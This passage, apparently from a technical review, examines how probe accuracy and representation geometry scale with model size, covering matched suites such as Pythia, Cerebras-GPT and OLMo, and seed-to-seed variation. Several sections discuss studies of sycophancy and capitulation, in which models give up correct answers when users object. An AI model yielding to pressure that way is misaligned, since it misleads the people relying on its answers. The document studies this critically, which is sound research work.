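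Depth is easier to rule out as the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, and Qwen3.5 has two pairs of models with equal depth. Across these three pairs and six tasks, the all-layer probe's error was on average about 30% lower in the larger model, as the size law predicts. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same width but different depths, so they would allow the reverse test.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks to check for memorisation. Extra width alone is unlikely to explain the results for truth, because an untrained network contains no information about where Bruce Darnell served, however wide it is. Width is a more serious concern for harmful requests, because the deciding words are in the text and random combinations of them might help a probe.

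A more likely explanation for the truth result is that larger models have learned more facts. Suppose a model has learned a share q of the facts, and the probe separates those statements perfectly but gives all the others the same middle score. It then makes mistakes only when comparing two statements that the model has no knowledge of, and it gets half of those wrong:

E = (1 − q)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts, and 0.056 to knowing 67%. So greater knowledge could produce the entire Qwen2.5 trend without any change in how the models represent truth.

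The sycophancy dataset provides some evidence against this. Wu and Wei built it from pairs that Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct had judged correctly, so even the smallest model should have known many of the facts. Yet the error fell faster than on the truth task (α = 0.41), from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B on the fitted curve. Some of the 0.5B model's correct judgements were probably guesses, so knowledge may still explain part of this fall.

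Neither law includes training length. The last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage, after about 1.4 million steps. If the error follows a power law in training steps, each doubling of steps cuts it by about 9%. At that rate, a sixfold increase in training text, like the one between Gemma 3 1B and 12B, would cut the error by about a fifth at a fixed model size, as much as a tenfold increase in size does in Ministral 3. The estimate assumes that one OLMo-3 model is typical, but it shows that token counts can matter as much as the differences Wu and Wei attribute to size. They leave a joint law in size and training length to future work.

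Ministral 3's slope may be flat because its three models inherited much of their structure from the same parent. With the last-token probe, its α was only 0.055, while three neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes gave at least 0.19. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from one family with three sizes.

### Does a capitulation direction emerge with scale?

A power law describes gradual improvement. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, instead report that a direction becomes usable only above a certain size. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Their procedure was as follows:

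1. Ask a model trivia questions from a pool of 568 and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Object in four ways: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress, or an appeal to what other people think. Each type has five wordings.
3. Have another language model judge whether the new answer is wrong (a flip) or still correct (a hold).
4. For each question that produced both outcomes, subtract the average activation vector before a hold from the average before a flip. Average these differences to get the direction.
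5. Leave out one question at a time, refit the direction on the rest, and use it to score the omitted question. Report the AUROC at the best layer.

Before collecting data, Aamir and Bin Adil set an AUROC threshold of 0.70 for a usable direction. The AUROC also had to beat a null baseline from shuffled labels. The table gives their results for eight instruct models. Its last two columns count the questions on which only plain doubt, or only distress, caused a flip.

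| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Flips after plain doubt only | Flips after distress only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 37 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 35 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 49 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 33 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 35 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 29 | 51 |
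| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 19 | 45 |

The three largest models pass and the five smaller ones fail, but this division depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, only Qwen2.5 7B would pass, and the direction would seem to appear at 7B and disappear at 14B. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that AUROC itself does not change abruptly, and they claim a step shape only for Qwen.

The AUROCs have no confidence intervals. If each question supplied two flips and two holds, the standard error would be about 0.03 for all but the smallest model. Llama 3.1 8B passed by 0.010, well within that error. The rise of 0.161 from Qwen2.5 3B to 7B is more than three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real for these prompts. The fall from 7B to 14B could easily be noise.

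Still, one large jump between neighbouring models is weak evidence of a threshold. The four Qwen scores from 1.5B to 14B also fit a gradual power law with an α of about 0.19, close to the value for truth, though they deviate from it by up to 0.06. The 3B and 14B models were exploratory additions. The preregistered comparison includes only two models per family, and AUROC would rise in both families by chance one time in four.

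The Llama series provides less evidence about the effect of model size than it seems to. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, Meta pruned the two smaller models from the 8B model in the same table, so the gradual rise may partly reflect what the smaller models inherited from the 8B model.

### What the capitulation probe could be reading

Each question has only one episode per type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always follow different types. In Qwen2.5 7B, plain doubt caused many more flips than distress did, so the direction from holds to flips will point partly from the wording of distress towards the wording of doubt. A probe could therefore score above 0.5 by recognising the type of objection, without detecting whether the model is about to flip.

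The table allows a rough check. Leaving out Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has too few questions, AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.86 with model size and the same correlation with how unequal the last two columns are. Seven models are too few to tell which of these matters. Aamir and Bin Adil recognised the problem and fitted a separate direction within each type of objection. The cosine similarities between these directions were all positive, so the models probably share some signal across types, but in Qwen2.5 7B the similarities were as low as 0.10.

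The study's positive control does not show that the low scores in small models are real absences, although Aamir and Bin Adil infer this from it. The same method separated episodes with an objection from those without one at an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. But the presence of an objection is obvious from the text, and a method can detect it perfectly while missing something subtler.

A shortage of examples could also lower the scores of the smallest models. On the truth task, Wu and Wei's last-token probe with 100 labels would get about 15% of the way from chance to its best AUROC at 0.5B, 30% at 1.5B, and roughly half at both 3B and 7B. If capitulation behaves similarly, the shortage helps explain the weak results below 3B, but not the jump from 3B to 7B.

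Aamir and Bin Adil also removed the direction from the activations to see whether behaviour changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the flip rate fell by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 8.3. This is the best evidence that the direction is involved in capitulation. In Llama 3.1 8B, flips did not fall, and the interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, they report no effect, but the interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the direction could matter just as much there as in the 7B model.

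### Wording and precision

Using one sentence per type of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier work found that distress flipped Llama 3.2 1B's answers far more often than plain doubt did, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings per type, that difference disappeared. Distress flipped 30 answers and plain doubt flipped 35, an odds ratio of 0.86. The earlier result concerned the model's answers, not a probe score, but a probe trained on those answers would have depended on wording in the same way.

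When Aamir and Bin Adil reran one model at two common 16-bit numerical precisions, 10% to 12% of the judge's labels differed from those at 32 bits. They therefore ran all eight models at 32 bits, which limited the study to models of at most 14B parameters.

The study's clearest size trend is in the models' answers. Aamir and Bin Adil divided the rate at which objections turned correct answers wrong by the rate at which they turned wrong answers correct. This ratio fell at every step in Qwen2.5, from 5.0 at 0.5B to 0.7 at 14B, and in Llama from 3.6 at 1B to 1.0 at 8B. Between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, it halved while the probe's AUROC barely changed.

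## Pythia and other suites trained on the same data

Researchers who want models of every size trained the same way usually have to train the models themselves. A few groups have done this and released their models as matched suites. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is one of the most widely used suites in studies of representations.

### How EleutherAI built Pythia

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. EleutherAI later added 14M and 31M models. At each step, every model trains on the same 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Any two sizes at the same step have therefore trained on the same text in the same order. After 143,000 steps, each model has trained on 299.9 billion tokens, slightly less than the whole Pile.

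Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. Probe results at each size can therefore be compared with a baseline from the untrained model of that size.

Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency across models over the performance of each one. For example, they used a batch size four to eight times larger than usual for models below 1B, and a layer design that other developers had advised against below 6B. The models still performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same sizes, so these choices do not seem to have hurt the small ones.

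Pythia also includes a second copy of the suite, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has 207 billion tokens, so training passes over it about one and a half times. Researchers can compare the two copies to check whether a size trend holds under this mild change in the data.

The first release was less uniform. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, and the others used 2 million. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models, but only to 10% of its peak in the rest. In 2023, EleutherAI retrained the suite with 2-million-token batches and a final learning rate of 10% of the peak at every size. The old models are still available under the label "v0". Using both versions in one study reintroduces a difference in batch size, and batch size affected effective rank in Kulkarni and colleagues'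 experiments.

### What still changes with size

The table lists the eight original sizes. An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, and head size is the width divided by the number of heads.

| Model | Width | Layers | Heads | Head size | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,300 |
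| 160M | 768 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,800 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 740 |
| 1.0B | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 32 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 110 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 44 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 36 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 |

The last column divides 299.9 billion tokens by each model's total parameters, which range from 70.4 million for the smallest model here to 11.8 billion for the largest. Excluding the embedding tables, these two models trained on about 15,900 and 26 tokens per parameter. By either count, the 70M model saw far more tokens relative to its size than the 12B model did.

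Tokens per parameter is inversely proportional to model size, so no regression on the finished models can separate their effects. The learning rate is nearly as hard to separate from size, because its logarithm has a correlation of −0.97 with log size. It falls by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The models' shape changes less regularly. The ratio of width to depth is 85 at 70M, 43 at 410M, 128 at 1B and 142 at 12B. These irregularities make some pairs of models more informative than others. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger one is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also differ in width but have the same depth and number of heads. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths.

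*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) used the 410M and 1.4B models to test whether a large model can be converted into a smaller one. A linear map between their representations, fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had an R² of 0.84. The map therefore accounts for most of the variance, but the small remainder can still contain a distinction that a probe is meant to detect.

### Half precision and faulty checkpoints

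EleutherAI also trained Pythia 1B in a different number format from the other original sizes. Those used float16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. The 1B used bfloat16, which has the range of 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits than float16. The 1B also has fewer layers than the 410M, and attention heads at least twice as wide as those of any other size. Any of these differences could cause a measurement to jump at 1B, so it makes sense to leave that model out when reading a trend across sizes, or at least to refit the trend without it.

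Half precision also hides the start of training. In a 16-bit checkpoint, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.000015. At the first training step, the 70M model's learning rate is about 0.0000007, and its optimiser moves each weight by roughly that amount, so the saved weight doesn't change. Larger models start with lower learning rates, so their first changes tend to stay invisible for longer. A study of how soon models of different sizes begin to change could end up measuring this rounding.

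Some released files have also had duplicate weights. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) left out Pythia 2.8B for this reason and counted only checkpoints with distinct weights at the other sizes. Comparing the files before running any probes is an easy way to detect duplicates.

Pythia Paths, an unsigned website about the suite's files, reports that until February 2026 the 14M and 31M repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. If so, earlier studies that included those sizes may have compared small models trained on one dataset with larger models trained on another. This could matter for Li and Kim's grammaticality study, in which Pythia 14M alone contributed 28% of the variation in log size.

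### Other matched suites

No other suite holds quite the same things fixed.

| Suite | Sizes | Held fixed across sizes | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | Text, order, number of tokens, batch size | Learning rate, shape, tokens per parameter |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B | Source of text, about 20 tokens per parameter | Number of tokens, batch size, learning rate, shape |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Main pretraining mixture | Number of tokens, learning rate, later training stages |
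| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | General pretraining recipe | Learning rate, batch size, shape |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | Corpus, about 100 tokens per parameter | Number of tokens, batch size, learning rate, shape |

The chipmaker Cerebras trained its suite on the Pile too. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their data and code. OLMo 2 is much closer to a modern model than Pythia is, with about 4 trillion training tokens for the 1B and 7B models, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B. But the institute built it mainly to perform well, and the last stages of training differ between sizes.

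DataDecide, from the same institute, trains its series of model sizes on each of 25 corpora, with three seeds. A researcher can fit a size trend for each corpus and see how much the slopes vary. Pythia allows this comparison only between two versions of one dataset. However, DataDecide's largest models have only 1B parameters. The Gemstones suite offers a wider range of width and depth combinations than Pythia.

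In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. All three have between 130M and 169M parameters. They trained each architecture with six seeds, and from step 80 onwards the models' log-probabilities for words had correlations of at least 0.93, even between architectures. These correlations compare outputs, not internal representations, and the runs lasted only 4,000 steps, but the results suggest that early in training the text matters more than the architecture.

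### Equal tokens and compute-optimal training

Unlike Pythia, Cerebras-GPT uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio estimated to give the best performance for a fixed computing budget. Its 111M model was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens and its 13B model on about 257 billion. Pythia 160M was trained on well over a hundred times as much text as the Cerebras 111M, while the largest models in the two suites were trained on similar amounts.

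Suppose a measure M depends on parameters N and tokens D as

log M = a × log N + b × log D + constant

In an equal-token suite D is constant, so the slope of log M on log N is a. In a compute-optimal suite D is 20N, so the slope is a + b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the slope is three times as steep in the compute-optimal suite. If a is 0.1 and b is −0.1, the compute-optimal suite has no trend, even though M increases with size when the amount of text is fixed.

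The equal-token slope describes how representations change with model size when the training corpus is fixed. If developers instead use a growing compute budget efficiently, they will also train larger models on more tokens, so the relevant slope is a + b. Neither slope describes the released families, whose developers trained small models far beyond the compute-optimal point.

Pythia's early checkpoints are a poor substitute for a compute-optimal suite. The 70M model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after about 670 steps, but its learning rate keeps rising until step 1,430. A model trained on only that much text would have lowered its learning rate by the end, and later stages of training can change a representation a good deal, as the drop in OLMo-3's probe error showed.

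### Does geometry align with prediction only in wide models?

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) makes the strongest claim about size and geometry based on Pythia. Xu asked whether distances between vectors at each layer align with the directions used by the unembedding, the model's output matrix.

The test compares alignment with those directions to alignment with random sets of the same number of directions. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the measured alignment exceeds the random average. Across seven Pythia sizes from 70M to 6.9B and three models from other families, the highest z-score in each model was between 9 and 24. All ten models therefore had some layer clearly organised for prediction.

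In the late layers, models with a width of at most 1,024 gradually lost this alignment during training, even while prediction kept improving. Models at least 2,048 wide kept it. Xu attributed the loss to a few dominant directions that moved away from what the unembedding reads. Removing those directions restored the alignment.

A simplified example shows how one direction can have this effect. Suppose the output matrix uses only half of a layer's directions. One direction outside that half holds 90% of the layer's variance, and the other 10% lies entirely within the half. The directions the matrix uses then capture 10% of the variance, while a random half captures about 50% on average, so the alignment looks much worse than chance. If the dominant direction is removed, the directions the matrix uses capture 100% of the remaining variance, and a random half still captures about 50%. The loss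 of alignment in small models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they lost any information that helps prediction.

The two groups also differ in head size and in training tokens per parameter. In Pythia, every model up to 1,024 wide has a head size of 64 and at least 740 tokens per parameter, while every wider model has larger heads and at most 300 tokens per parameter. Since the small models lost their alignment gradually, training length could explain the difference, and wider models might lose theirs too if they trained for longer. Pythia 1B would need about 2.5 times its training text to reach the 410M's tokens per parameter, and no released Pythia checkpoint goes that far.

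The z-scores are also hard to compare between sizes. The spread among random sets of directions depends on the model's width and on how evenly the variance is distributed, so a z-score of 24 in one model and 9 in another does not necessarily mean that alignment is stronger in the first. A change from clearly above chance to below it is easier to interpret.

In November 2026, Xu replaced the paper with a different one, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026). Its main text no longer argues that scale determines the geometry. The three models from outside Pythia are now Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, all at least 2,048 wide. They can support the claim that wide models keep their alignment, but not the claim that narrow ones lose it.

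Xu changed the final activation vector along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In all ten models, from 70M to 8B parameters, these changes moved the token scores less than random changes of equal length did, but on average altered the prediction several times as much. This happens because the distance the scores move depends equally on every token in the vocabulary, while the prediction depends mostly on the differences between a few likely tokens.

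This counts against the May paper's premise that distances carry the meaning of a representation. If small distances can decide the prediction, a layer's overall distances may be a poor measure of how well it serves prediction. The May result is still an interesting pattern in one suite, but it needs to be replicated in narrow models from another suite, and it should no longer be treated as Xu's current conclusion.

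### Reading an association from the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha, writing in September 2026, looked for a category that appears only in the prompt. They gave each model a list that assigns a task to each of several names, added some distracting words, and asked for one name's task. They made new pairings of names and tasks for every trial, so the model could not have learned the answer in pretraining.

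A probe used the middle layer's activations at the last token of the question to predict which of 25 tasks the question involved. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.04. A probe that detects which six tasks appear in the prompt, but not which name goes with which task, would reach 0.167 by guessing among those six. Ravulapalli and Chadha sensibly use this higher figure as their baseline.

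At 160M and 410M, accuracy did not rise significantly during training and ended near the baseline. At 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, it rose steadily and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. Among the sizes tested, the ability to read the association therefore emerges between 410M and 1B, and a further sevenfold increase in size adds little accuracy.

Pythia 1B's unusual arithmetic and shape are unlikely to explain the jump, because the 1.4B model performs about as well without them. The 1.4B model has the same depth and number of heads as the 410M, so the difference between those two probably comes from width, or from something that changes with it, such as head size or tokens per parameter. The use of a fixed middle layer doesn't seem to be responsible either, because the 410M model's accuracy stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 in a separate implementation that chose the best layer on other data.

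The plateau from 1B to 6.9B is less certain. Another implementation, which shares no analysis code with the first, chose its layer using a separate set of examples and scored 0.972 on Pythia 1.4B, where the original probe scored about 0.7. Probe design can therefore change the score on one model by almost 0.3, and the plateau might reflect the limits of the first probe. The difference between 410M and 1.4B is better supported, because two implementations found accuracy near or below the baseline at 410M and two found it far above the baseline at 1.4B.

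The larger models in this comparison each come from a single training run. Van der Wal et al. (2025) released nine extra runs at each of five Pythia sizes, but the largest of those sizes is 410M.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also report results for OLMo 2. Accuracy ended at 2.33 times the baseline at 1B and 1.58 times at 13B, so the largest model did not improve most on the baseline. The 7B series reached only 1.20 times, but it stops after 34 billion tokens. The release doesn't include the code that produced these probes, so nobody can check how Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer or built the trials. They rightly treat the OLMo results as descriptive, so there is good evidence for the size pattern from Pythia but very little from elsewhere.

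### Copying from context in two suites

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on the outputs of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, not their representations. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word because it has just appeared.

Kukreja and colleagues put text containing a wrong answer before a question and measured how much that answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) rose. For a question about the capital of Germany, the text could be a sentence about another capital (related), an unrelated fact (irrelevant), a single random word, or a false claim that the capital is Munich (counterfactual). When a word's logit rises by 1, its odds against a word whose logit stays the same become about 2.7 times as high.

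They fitted a power law, with the rise proportional to Nᵇ. The table gives the exponent b and the rises in the smallest and largest models.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT b | 111M to 13B | Pythia b | 410M to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | 9.69 to 2.30 | −0.26 | 4.85 to 2.06 |
| Related | −0.14 | 7.06 to 3.90 | −0.09 | 4.78 to 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | 3.02 to 4.61 | +0.08 | 2.09 to 2.72 |
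| Random | +0.22 | 0.82 to 1.97 | +0.16 | 1.68 to 2.78 |

In both suites, larger models are less affected by false or related statements and more affected by irrelevant ones. In Cerebras-GPT, the false statement multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to an unaffected word by about 16,000 in the smallest model and by 10 in the largest. Leaving out Pythia 1B hardly changes the Pythia suite's exponents for counterfactual and random contexts, which are −0.26 and +0.14 respectively.

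All four exponents are further from zero in Cerebras-GPT than in Pythia. Larger Cerebras models also trained for longer, so this would be expected if more text and more parameters change entrainment in the same direction. In that case, b in the notation above would be about −0.07 for counterfactual contexts. But the difference may be noise, because the 95% interval for the Cerebras exponent (−0.44 to −0.22) includes Pythia's value.

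The counterfactual rise falls with model size in both Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, but in Cerebras-GPT most of the fall is over by 2.7B. The rise is 2.46 at that size, then 2.77 and 2.30 in the two larger models. In Pythia it keeps falling, from 2.93 at 2.8B to 2.34 and then 2.06. A power law fits the Cerebras-GPT points well (R² = 0.93) but would probably predict the rise in a larger model poorly.

The Pythia results also contain a discrepancy. Kukreja and colleagues report the correct answer's rise minus the wrong answer's as a separate measure, which equals the difference between the two rises in their table for Cerebras-GPT but often not for Pythia. At 410M with related contexts, the two rises are 3.32 and 4.78, a difference of −1.46, but the table gives −2.41. The trends for counterfactual and random contexts have the same direction with either version, so the discrepancy affects the exponents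 more than the main conclusion.

### What a second suite adds

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that the pattern probably reflects fundamental properties of transformers. They describe Pythia and Cerebras-GPT as having different training data, but both suites were trained on the Pile. Because Cerebras chose different batch sizes, learning rates and token counts, the agreement between the suites makes it unlikely that Pythia's choices caused the trends. The Pile itself could still be the cause. Repeating the analysis on OLMo 2 would test this, as would repeating it on DataDecide's models trained on other corpora, for sizes up to 1B.

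The four matching directions are also weaker evidence than four separate replications. If the second suite's directions were random and independent, all four would match one time in 16. But the two contexts that carry relevant meaning tend to move together, as do the two that don't, so the chance of a full match could be closer to one in four.

Two suites can show the same trend and still differ in their values. With irrelevant contexts, the largest Cerebras model has a rise of 4.61 and the largest Pythia model 2.72, although they are similar in size and read similar amounts of the Pile. The ratio between these values, 1.7, is larger than the change across the whole size range of either suite. A researcher who took a small model from one suite and a large one from the other could get almost any trend.

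A stricter test is to fit a relationship in one suite and apply it unchanged to another. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) did this with a relation between prediction and human meaning, fitting it on Pythia and applying it to five OLMo checkpoints and five other models. A failed prediction in such a test would be informative even if the second suite had too few sizes to fit a trend of its own.

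Comparisons over training time also need a second suite because models in one suite share a training schedule. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the unembedding reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B. All Pythia models stop raising their learning rate at step 1,430, within the same window, so the similar timing may come from the shared schedule rather than from a stage of learning that does not depend on size. In OLMo 2 7B, which has a different recipe, the change also peaked in the first few percent of training. An early reorganisation therefore looks general, but this result does not show that its exact timing is. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) likewise found the same sequence of geometric phases in OLMo and Pythia.

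Even a perfectly matched suite estimates the effect of size under only one training recipe. Adding sizes and prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show how the effect varies between recipes. In Wu and Wei's five families, the slope α for truth averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of that spread is noise from short series, and some may come from families whose training changed with size. If even half of the spread reflects real differences between recipes, a slope measured exactly in one suite could easily be off by 25% for another developer's models.

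## Repeated training runs at the same size

The Pythia suite has one trained model per size above 410M parameters. A training run starts from random weights and processes the training text in a random order, so repeating it with another seed would give a slightly different model and probe score.

A researcher with one run per size can't directly estimate how large that difference would be, because a standard deviation needs at least two runs, however many prompts they use. The distances between the models and a fitted line include the effect of the seed, but also any error in the line's shape and anything unusual about one model, such as Pythia 1B's number format.

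### Ten runs at each of five sizes

To measure this variation, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new models, nine at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the original Pythia models, that makes ten per size.

Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so two runs train on the same documents but in different sequences. Six additional 160M models separate the two sources of randomness, with only the batches changed in three and only the starting weights changed in the other three.

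Changing only one source of randomness between runs may produce almost as much variation in loss as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs for each kind of seed, using 300M-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both changed would be about 0.0105.

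Earlier multi-seed releases covered fewer sizes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 runs of BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words. A correlation that measures gender bias averaged 0.45 across seeds. Its spread was 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Also in 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues released GPT-2 models with five seeds each at 124M and 355M parameters. Michaelov and colleagues later found one outlying checkpoint among the larger models that noticeably widened the confidence interval.

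### What the probes found

Van der Wal and colleagues trained description-length probes on seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), named entities, word meaning, sentiment and topic. Each probe's input is a learned weighted average of all the layers, so the researcher doesn't have to pick the best layer.

The reported results use three measures. Macro-F1 measures classification performance, giving every category equal weight. The codelength ratio is the probe's description length on the trained model divided by its description length on the untrained model of the same size, and lower is better. The subspace angle measures how far a probe's directions move between consecutive checkpoints, from 0° (no change) to 90°.

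Macro-F1 rose with size on both syntactic and semantic tasks. The codelength ratio ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models above 100M parameters on semantic tasks, but ended at similar values across all sizes on syntactic tasks. The syntactic ratios may be similar because extra width makes syntactic labels easier to read even without training, so the untrained baseline improves along with the trained model.

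Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the trends in macro-F1 and codelength hold across seeds. However, they show the standard deviations only as shaded bands on charts, so anyone who wants to know how often the results for neighbouring sizes overlap would have to rerun the probes on the public checkpoints.

The subspace angle compares checkpoints within one run, so it doesn't measure how similar two seeds are. It ended near 20° at every size, with no clear size trend. It peaked around step 2,000, when the learning rate was highest, and then fell, so the small final angle may mostly reflect smaller updates.

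Each of the three measures followed a similar path through training at every size, with average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angle. These correlations combine all tasks and checkpoints, so they would be high if every size improved at about the same time and had its lowest scores on the same tasks, even if the final scores differed a lot.

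Runs with similar averages can also give different answers to the same questions. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds ended at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Studies like Aamir and Bin Adil's keep only the questions a model answers correctly, so another seed would produce a different set of questions.

### Two unstable runs

Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their training loss and unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found no such outliers at the four smaller sizes. The original 410M model, which most researchers use, is not one of the two.

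Two of the ten 410M runs were unstable, so a researcher who had trained just one would have had about a one in five chance of getting an unstable run, though the count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. These runs also don't establish whether larger models are more prone to instability, because two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would land on the same size 18% of the time.

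### How often single runs show the wrong order

Suppose the true averages at two sizes differ by Δ, and scores at both sizes vary between seeds with standard deviation s. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the difference between one run at each size has a standard deviation of s√2. The probability that the two runs appear in the wrong order is

P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ / (s√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

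| True gap, in seed standard deviations | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

If a probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds and the true gap between two model sizes is 0.03, comparing one run per size will give the wrong order 14% of the time. Averaging three runs per size would reduce this to about 3%.

Published results allow a similar calculation for one internal measure, the peak strength of attention heads' attention to the previous token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured this in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). It rose with log size, with a slope of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.01.

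The standard error depends on how much individual runs vary around the line, so it can be used to recover that variation. For these 36 runs, the squared deviations of log₁₀ size from its mean add up to 10.45, and the square root is 3.23. The expected gap between 160M and 410M, a difference of 0.409 in log₁₀ size, is therefore

(0.07 / 0.01) × (0.409 / 3.23) ≈ 0.89 standard deviations

One run at each of these sizes would show the wrong order about 27% of the time, or between 9% and 35% allowing for rounding in the published figures. For 14M and 410M, the chance is about 1%. One run at each of the four sizes would put them all in the right order 37% of the time, even though the 36 runs together leave little doubt about the trend. The calculation assumes a straight-line trend and equal variation at every size.

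Trott also found that these heads consistently formed around step 1,000, but their location varied. In the 14M model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Measuring such a property at a fixed layer could add to the variation between seeds.

### When runs either succeed or fail

A normal distribution poorly describes abilities that some runs learn and others don't. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of the fifty PolyPythias models could continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

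The ability appeared suddenly, along with new attention patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the checkpoint just before the change, they recovered most of the improvement. The patterns therefore seem to be what the unsuccessful runs lacked.

With one run per size, a gradual rise in the share of runs that learn a distinction can look like a threshold. If 40% of runs learn it at one size and 80% at the next, comparing one run at each size will show a jump 48% of the time, no difference 44% of the time and a reversal 8% of the time.

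Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of split in larger models. They reset the last attention layer and output matrix of Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, then trained 80 versions of each on text that included multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the training mix, the 0.5B models fell into two groups, one that got almost no answers right and one that scored at or above chance. The 1.5B models consistently scored around chance or above it.

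Most of the weights began the same in all 80 versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much full pretraining runs would differ. But it is a reason to be cautious about the jump in the capitulation probe's AUROC between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, which is based on one model at each size.

### Repeated runs above 1B

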